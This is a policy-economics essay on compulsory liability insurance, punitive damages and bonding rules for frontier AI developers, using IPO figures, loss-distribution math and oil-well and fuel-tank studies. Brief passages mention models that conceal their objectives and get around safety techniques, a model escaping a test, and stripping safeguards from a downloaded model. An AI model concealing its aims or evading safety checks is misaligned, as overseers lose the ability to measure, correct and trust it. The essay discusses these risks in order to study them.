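Anthropic's market value is much larger than its cash, but changes in that value do not change how much cash the company has to pay compensation. On November 18, 2026, the company priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares reached $114.99 the next day, putting the value above $2 trillion, and then fell to around $95 by early afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading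 debut after record IPO* (2026). That fall cut Anthropic's market value by about $360 billion within hours.

Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, which belong to investors. The offering raised $81.3 billion in cash, but some of it did not go to the company. Anthropic stated in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

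A company can turn its market value into money for victims by selling new shares, but it would have to sell them after the accident. At $83 a share, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 600 million shares, increasing the number of shares by 3%. If a catastrophe cut the price by 90%, it would have to sell 6 billion shares to raise the same amount, increasing the number by a third.

Investors might also refuse to buy new shares at any price. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets and owes victims $200 billion. If new investors put in $50 billion, victims are entitled to all $150 billion and the investors get nothing. A developer can therefore raise money after an accident only while investors believe it is worth more than it owes. BP stayed solvent, yet its share price fell by about half in the two months after the explosion.

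### Developers that could pay $20 billion

Trout expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which each had yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, to survive a $20 billion judgment. Trout doubted that Anthropic, which then had revenue of about $2 billion a year, could pay one. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay such a judgment six times.

Trout also considered xAI fairly safe, partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. That is a weak reason, because limited liability means Musk would not have to pay. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Victims could count on that money only if a court held SpaceX itself liable.

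The judgment-proof argument for compulsory insurance doesn't apply to the largest developers at $20 billion of cover, the most that any insurance market is likely to offer. These developers already stand to lose the full $20 billion, and a policy would transfer that loss to an insurer. The argument still applies to smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral, which in mid-2025 had annual revenue of about $100 million and about $30 million respectively.

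Cash on hand also overstates what victims of a bankrupt developer would receive, because other creditors would share it. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. Suppose a catastrophe left it owing victims $200 billion, and it went bankrupt with its $131 billion intact. Suppliers would resell most of the computing capacity, but might still claim 30% of the commitments, or about $269 billion. If suppliers had the same priority as victims, both would receive 28 cents on the dollar, and victims would get $56 billion. A law could prevent this by giving victims priority over suppliers.

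### How much of the danger a limit covers

A $20 billion policy would pay for Deepwater Horizon only in part, but most accidents would be smaller. To judge a limit, one therefore needs to know how often losses of each size occur. Insurers often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which small disasters are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. For accidents that cause at least $1 billion of damage, it gives:

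chance that the loss exceeds x = (1/x)^a

where x is in billions of dollars and a is the tail index. A lower a makes enormous losses more likely. If a is 1.2, about six in every 100 such accidents cost more than $10 billion. If a is 1.05, about nine do.

The average loss is a ÷ (a − 1), which is $6 billion when a is 1.2 and $21 billion when a is 1.05. A policy with a limit of L billion dollars pays the whole loss or L, whichever is smaller, so its average payment is:

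average payment = (a − (1/L)^(a−1)) ÷ (a − 1)

Dividing the average payment by the average loss gives the share of expected loss that the policy covers:

covered share = 1 − (1/a)(1/L)^(a−1)

With a limit of $20 billion and a tail index of 1.2, the average payment is $3.25 billion, or 54% of the $6 billion average loss.

| Limit | Accidents paid in full, a = 1.2 | Expected loss covered, a = 1.2 | Accidents paid in full, a = 1.05 | Expected loss covered, a = 1.05 |
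|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 56% | 27% | 52% | 8% |
| $20 billion | 97% | 54% | 96% | 18% |
| $1 trillion | 99.97% | 79% | 99.93% | 33% |

A $20 billion policy would pay in full for at least 95% of accidents that cause more than $1 billion in harm, but it could still leave most of the expected harm uncovered. Even if the insurer priced the policy perfectly, the developer would pay only for the covered share.

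Both values of a are illustrative, because there have been too few AI accidents to estimate the real one. The formula also allows losses above $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. When a is 1.05, the portion of losses above that amount accounts for more than half of the expected loss. If losses were capped at $100 trillion, a $20 billion policy would cover 39% of the expected loss instead of 18%. When a is 1.2, the cap would raise the share only from 54% to 59%.

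A developer's own money also covers losses up to a limit, so the same formula shows that a $20 billion policy would add the most coverage for developers with the least money. With a at 1.2, a start-up that can pay $1 billion covers 17% of the expected loss, and the policy raises that to 55%. A developer with $131 billion already covers 69%, and the policy adds less than one percentage point.

### When nobody is left to pay

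Some people in the industry fear a loss that no insurance limit could cover. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Trout quotes the same estimate as the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, which could include disasters that leave survivors.

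After extinction there would be no one to compensate, and no courts or insurers. Even a government could not pay, as Trout noted in 2024. Financial markets would not price the danger properly either. An investor in a catastrophe bond has no reason to demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, because extinction would make every investment worthless.

A charge can therefore affect the risk of extinction only if developers pay it beforehand, as they would under Trout's compulsory indemnity. Trout accepts that for such risks the fee is really a tax. The difficulty is the size of the fee, because the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion even at $1 million per life, far below the $10 million or more that American regulators commonly use.

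| Chance of extinction from one training run | Fee equal to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $8 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $800 billion |
| One in 100 | $80 trillion |

The richest developers could pay the smallest of these fees. The larger fees would stop the training run as effectively as a ban, and a regulator who believed the danger was that high could refuse permission instead.

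The risk of dying in an extinction themselves may not be enough to make the people who run a developer careful. Trout points out that many leaders in the industry believe whoever builds the most powerful AI first will decide humanity's future. Someone with that belief may take a serious risk of extinction to keep a less careful rival from building it first.

### Precautions that prevent small and large accidents

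Weil argues persuasively that insurance could reduce catastrophic risk even if it covers too little of the harm. To avoid ordinary claims, an insurer might require a developer to protect its models against theft, contain them during tests and monitor its agents, and the same measures would make a catastrophe less likely. Weil cites the Hugging Face breach, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment caused a fairly small accident, and argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures.

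Suppose a small developer has a $20 billion insurance policy and few other assets, and its insurer adjusts the premium to the developer's conduct. Each year the developer has a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Better containment would halve both chances.

| Benefit of better containment | To the developer, through its premium | To society |
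|---|---|---|
| Fewer $5 billion accidents | $25 million a year | $25 million a year |
| Fewer $1 trillion catastrophes | $10 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Total | $35 million a year | $525 million a year |

If the containment costs $30 million a year, the developer buys it, and society gets $500 million of protection against catastrophe, largely as a by-product. If it costs $50 million, the developer doesn't buy it, even though the benefit to society is more than ten times the cost. Shared precautions therefore help most when they cost little compared with the losses from the small accidents they prevent.

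Other precautions work only against catastrophes. Research into whether a very capable model is hiding its aims might not prevent any ordinary accidents. In the example, such research would be worth at most $10 million a year to the developer, even if it halved the chance of catastrophe.

Trout gives some evidence that developers neglect work on preventing catastrophes. A company can win customers by fixing a model that invents facts, but it wins few by preventing a rare disaster. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to get more priority. About as many said so when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, but fewer wanted "much more" priority. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is consistent with that view, but it measures what researchers want rather than what developers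 spend.

Trout still expects work on smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two share causes. But preventing visible accidents could sometimes conceal a larger danger. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. An insurer that gave discounts for a clean record could reward a developer whose model had learned to hide its misbehavior. Insurers would need to test for concealment as well as count accidents.

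### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that a developer pay punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for risking a catastrophe. The developer would owe them after a smaller accident, while it is still solvent and the courts are still open.

For example, a developer with $100 billion might contain its models poorly during tests. Each year this creates a 2% chance of a near miss, such as a break-in that costs another company $50 million, and a 0.1% chance of a $1.1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $100 billion after the catastrophe, so $1 trillion would go unpaid. The award after a near miss should make up for that missing $1 trillion:

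award = unpaid harm × (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of near miss)

$1 trillion × (0.1% ÷ 2%) = $50 billion

Suppose better containment would cost $300 million a year and halve both chances. Without punitive damages, it would save the developer about $50 million a year, nearly all from the lower chance of losing everything in a catastrophe, so the developer would not buy it. With the punitive award, it would save another $500 million a year, because the yearly chance of owing $50 billion would fall from 2% to 1%. The developer would then buy the containment, because the total savings of about $550 million, which equal the benefit to society, are more than the containment's cost.

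That result depends on the court knowing how often near misses turn into catastrophes.

| Catastrophes per near miss, as the court sees it | Award |
|---|---|
| One in 20 | $50 billion |
| One in 200 | $5 billion |
| One in 2,000 | $500 million |

Expert witnesses could easily disagree by this much, and Trout thinks such erratic awards would give developers little guidance about what to fix. Trout also doubts that accidents closely related to uninsurable disasters will be easy to find.

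The judgment-proof problem, which the award was meant to solve, would also limit its effect. A start-up with $2 billion could lose at most $2 billion after a near miss, so better containment would save it about $20 million a year instead of $500 million. Compulsory insurance might not help, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $50 billion award is 1,000 times the $50 million loss. At nine times the loss, the award would be $450 million, and avoiding it would be worth only $4.5 million a year to the developer.

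Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. In a lawsuit over a break-in at one company, nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would not be parties. Congress could instead create a civil penalty for near misses, although a developer would probably challenge a $50 billion penalty as an excessive fine.

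A lawsuit also requires a plaintiff who suffered a loss. Hugging Face could sue over the July breach. But if a model escaped a test and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, nobody would have a claim, however close it had come to a catastrophe. A $50 billion penalty would give the developer a reason to keep the escape secret, so the penalty would have to come with a duty to report such events and let inspectors see the developer's logs.

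## Effects on risk-taking and on small firms

A financial responsibility requirement can reduce accidents by making the firms that stay in business more careful and by driving out those that cannot get the insurance or bond. These departures are a loss if some of the firms were worth keeping. Frontier developers have never operated under such a rule, but economists have measured both effects among Texas oil producers and among owners of underground fuel tanks in the Midwest.

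### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond against environmental costs that it might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating license, in a month assigned by the state regulator. A firm due to renew in February 2002 could wait until February 2003 to post a bond, while a similar firm due in March 2002 needed one immediately. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this difference in timing to measure the rule's effects.

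According to the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, four-fifths of the firms had revenue below about $1.05 million a year in 2010 dollars, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000.

The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. The data cover roughly 6,700 firms each year, so this amounts to about 350 to 450 extra departures, nearly all of them by the small firms.

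| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These figures cover firms that were already producing before 1997, and each year runs from March to February. Fewer firms left in 2003 than in 2001, so the rule may have hastened some departures that would have happened soon anyway. Neighboring Louisiana had no such jump, so a nationwide slump cannot explain it. Boomhower uses Louisiana's producers as a comparison and estimates the rule's effect at 7.5 percentage points.

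Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when the bond came into force. Much of the lost production moved elsewhere, mostly to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it, and the increase was even larger for their better leases. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that the cost of this production to society may have exceeded its benefit.

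Pollution fell sharply after the rule. The number of unplugged "orphan" wells left behind by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter overall, and by a third among the smaller firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana.

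Both effects contributed. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that small drillers' violations fell noticeably while large drillers' did not change, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market.

Violations dropped when the law passed, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have started complying with the rules early because the companies selling the bonds looked at a driller's history. Some other change in Texas that summer could also have caused the drop, though Boomhower checked every rule the state regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found nothing likely to explain the results.

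The bonds did not end the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic, leaving many wells abandoned.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required American gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Owners can buy at least $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund that offers similar cover. Small businesses protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive and that many stations would close. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by creating funds that paid for cleanups mostly from a gasoline tax. Owners also paid a small fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, which was the same for a new fiberglass tank as for a rusting steel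 one.

By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

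| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal law also required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Across about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Cleanups averaged $125,000 each, so Michigan saved about $400 million.

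The premiums show how this could happen. One large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums. Putting off the work for a year saved only about $2,700 in financing and other costs, so waiting cost the owner more than replacing the tanks right away, though it was cheaper under a state fund.

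Michigan's sites closed no faster than its neighbors'. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in use fell from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. Michigan improved more than Illinois, and Yin and colleagues attribute about half of the difference to sites that operated throughout the period and the other half to sites that closed, which in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

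The evidence that firms took greater care is stronger than the evidence that the departures were useful. Michigan's closing sites leaked 1.7 times as often as Illinois's before the switch to private insurance and 1.8 times as often after it. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 per 100 sites. Compared with that, the actual rate of 2.56 implies about 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200, which is still a considerable number.

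Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the fine for concealment was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. They recommend repeating the comparison in the nine other states that had closed their funds by 2007.

### Why drillers left and gas stations stayed

All three Midwestern states required financial responsibility throughout the study, so Michigan's experience shows what happens when the price of cover starts to follow risk, whereas Texas introduced a new requirement. The financial burden on each firm was also very different. Michigan's private insurance typically cost a station $1,000 to $3,000 a year, on a site that had cost $100,000 or more to acquire and develop. For a Texas driller with revenue of $20,000, even a $2,000 yearly charge would take a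 tenth of that revenue.

A firm may need its own cash to meet a requirement even when the rules accept a surety bond. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes M&K Oil, a small family company that tried several times to buy a bond but found no seller. It had to post the full amount in cash, which can take money a company needs for daily operations.

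Shavell argues that minimum asset rules can exclude firms that ought to operate, while compulsory insurance need not. M&K's experience is relevant here because, if no insurer will sell the policy, a firm can comply only by having enough money of its own. Among AI start-ups, the insurance requirement would then favor those that investors were most excited about, though investors' excitement is a poor indicator of safety.

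Shavell's argument also assumes that the premium is close to the expected harm. Suppose a small developer makes a profit of $20 million a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm. Its expected harm is $5 million a year, less than its profit, so it should operate, and it could afford a $5 million premium. But if insurers charge 8% of a $500 million limit, the middle of the range they quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, the premium is $40 million and the developer closes. That premium would equal the expected harm only if the yearly chance were 8%. As long as insurers charge this much for uncertainty, compulsory insurance can also exclude worthwhile firms.

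A different version of Shavell's model is less favorable to poor firms. Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* assumes that care makes the accident smaller, and finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy. Suppose a developer with $1 billion could install monitoring that would catch a runaway model early and limit the damage to $3 billion instead of $10 billion. Society would lose $7 billion less, but the developer would lose its $1 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to install the monitoring. Much AI safety work is meant to limit damage in this way, including systems for shutting down a misbehaving model quickly.

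### What $40 million means to a developer

The burden of a $40 million premium depends on the developer's size.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 40% |
| $500 million | 8% |
| $5 billion | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.08% |

Cohere was in the top row in mid-2025, and Anthropic is now near the bottom one.

Comparing the premium with revenue exaggerates the burden on a start-up that spends investors' money, so it is useful to compare it with the cost of training as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An annual premium of $40 million would equal 8% of a $500 million training run and 2% of a $2 billion one. A start-up able to raise $2 billion for one model can probably raise another $40 million to insure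 it. A developer that had found a way to build a capable model for $50 million would find the premium much harder to bear.

The table is the basis of the complaint that compulsory insurance would protect incumbents. The company in the bottom row could pay for a $500 million accident from its cash and would hardly notice the premium. Its small competitor would have to spend 40 cents of every dollar it earned on the premium. If the competitor gave up, the large company could take its customers. A large developer might therefore support a mandate even if it didn't expect the mandate to improve safety.

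In Texas, this kind of shift helped the environment because production moved to firms that polluted less. AI might not follow the same pattern, because the largest developers train the most capable models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Fewer competitors could also mean higher prices and fewer approaches to safety. But with fewer companies competing for market share, each might feel less pressure to release a model early.

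Insurance can also help small companies compete. Trout notes one argument for this, that smaller companies struggle to spread their own risks. A hospital might buy from a start-up with a $500 million policy when it would not trust the start-up's own balance sheet. This only helps if the start-up can afford the policy, and a start-up that could buy one for much less than it was worth to the company would not need a mandate to do so.

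### Thresholds, scaled cover and subsidies

The usual way to spare small firms is to exempt them. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires disclosure instead of insurance. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An insurance mandate with the same thresholds would exempt the developer in the top row of the table.

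A revenue threshold creates a sudden jump in cost. A developer with $499 million of revenue would pay nothing, and one with $501 million would pay $40 million. If the developer kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need another $200 million of revenue to recover the $40 million. It might prefer to stay below the threshold for a year or two, or give its model away in some markets.

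Thresholds based on computing power have other problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. They also say that computing power is hard to measure. A law would have to specify, for example, whether to count the computing power used to produce artificial training data or used in failed training runs. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend using a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing instead.

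A threshold based on total spending works better for disclosure rules than for insurance requirements. A regulator seeking information about the most advanced models can reasonably focus on the companies that spend the most. But a spending threshold for insurance would exempt the companies least able to pay for an accident, as the FRONTIER Act's size categories would.

Supporters of a mandate can therefore answer the complaint that it favors incumbents by arguing that firms too poor to pay for the harm they might do are the ones the rule should reach. If such a firm can profit only because strangers bear its risks without compensation, its exit is a gain. This argument is persuasive when the premium reflects the danger a firm poses. It is much less persuasive when most of the premium covers the insurer's uncertainty about that danger, because a safe start-up and a reckless one would then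 pay the same amount.

Lawmakers could scale the required cover to a developer's activity. If the limit had to equal a tenth of yearly revenue and insurers still charged 8% of the limit, every developer would pay 0.8% of revenue, which would remove both the sudden jump and the advantage of size. But the developer with $100 million of revenue would need only $10 million of cover, or 1% of the losses from a billion-dollar accident. The developer with $50 billion would need a $5 billion policy, ten times the amount at which Trout expects the ordinary market to run out. Scaling by computing power would match cover to danger somewhat better, but it would raise the counting difficulties that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

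A ban on captives would do little to reduce the difference in burden between large and small developers. If about half of a $40 million premium goes toward claims, a large developer that insured itself would save at most the other $20 million or so, which is 0.04% of $50 billion. The better reasons for a ban are that it would subject large developers to outside scrutiny and keep them in the market that small developers depend on.

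A subsidy would help small developers more, but it should preserve their incentive to reduce risk, which the fuel tank funds failed to do. When gas stations complained, lawmakers set a flat fee, and the owners lost their reason to replace old tanks. Lawmakers could instead have based the fee on risk and had the government pay part of it. Washington State does something like this by selling cheap reinsurance to private tank insurers, which must pass the savings on to tank owners. For AI, the government could give every small developer a fixed credit of $30 million toward its premium. A developer charged $40 million would pay $10 million. If better security cut the premium to $35 million, the developer would pay $5 million and keep the whole saving.

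Such a credit would cost taxpayers $300 million a year for ten developers. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much competition the developers provide. The credit would also keep in business some firms whose risks exceed their benefits, unless insurers could refuse to cover them.

### Released weights and foreign developers

A developer that releases its model's weights may have little revenue to pay a premium. A revenue threshold would often exempt it, although a released model can do as much harm as one sold by subscription. The requirement would fall hardest on nonprofits and researchers if the threshold were based on computing power alone. The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. An insurance law could copy that exemption for experiments on closed systems, but it would be hard to justify once a university released a dangerous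 model to the public.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also fall outside a mandate. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the limit. A small firm could download a frontier model, remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of that power and sell the result without qualifying as a frontier developer. To include this firm, a mandate would have to cover the removal of safeguards separately.

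Oil wells and gas stations cannot move, so neither study shows how many firms would relocate to avoid a requirement. AI developers can train models in other countries and sell them online. The RAISE Act limits the advantage of moving by covering models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. Under an insurance requirement with similar scope, a foreign company that wanted American customers would need the same insurance as a domestic one, much as a foreign tanker needs insurance to dock at an American port.

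This works only if the authorities can keep an uninsured model out. They could order a cloud company to stop hosting it, or fine businesses that bought access, but neither step would do much about weights that people had already downloaded. A foreign developer with no sales or assets in the United States could ignore both the mandate and a court judgment. Domestic developers that released weights would then pay for insurance that their foreign competitors avoided, even though the foreign models posed the same danger to Americans. The best remedy would be international agreement on the requirement. Without one, lawmakers could require insurance from American companies that use an uninsured foreign model commercially, so that victims would at least have someone to sue.

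### Subsidiaries with little money

A rich developer can also make itself judgment-proof. Suppose a company with $50 billion of revenue sets up a subsidiary with $100 million of assets to train and test its models. The subsidiary buys the compulsory $500 million policy, and one of its models then causes $10 billion of damage. Unless a court holds the parent liable, victims can collect at most $600 million. If the parent had trained the model itself, they could have sued it for the full $10 billion.

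Oil companies have done similar things. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes how Remnant acquired several hundred aging wells that larger companies had drilled decades before. Remnant arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years, and its leaders shuffled assets and liabilities between companies they managed. The bonds were so small that operators had little reason to plug wells to get them back.

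Boomhower identified 1,175 of 10,489 Texas operators as sharing ownership with at least one other. Treating each related group as a single firm barely changed the results, so most departures in the study were real, rather than companies transferring their wells to a sister firm. But the license records show only some of these relationships.

The RAISE Act counts the revenue of all affiliated companies toward its threshold. A mandate with the same rule would stop a large developer from escaping it by training models in a small subsidiary, but it would not make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts. A law could therefore require the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's debts to victims, including those above the policy limit. The guarantee should come from the company that holds most of the group's money, since coal companies used subsidiaries' financial statements to qualify for self-bonding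 while their parents were failing. A minimum asset rule would also help by forcing the parent to put money into the subsidiary. The usual objection that such a rule excludes worthwhile firms has little force when the parent is rich.

A developer could also sell an old model to a buyer that could never pay for the harm the model might do, as oil companies do with old wells. Under the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. An insurance law could require the buyer to prove at that point that it is insured, and keep the seller responsible until it does.
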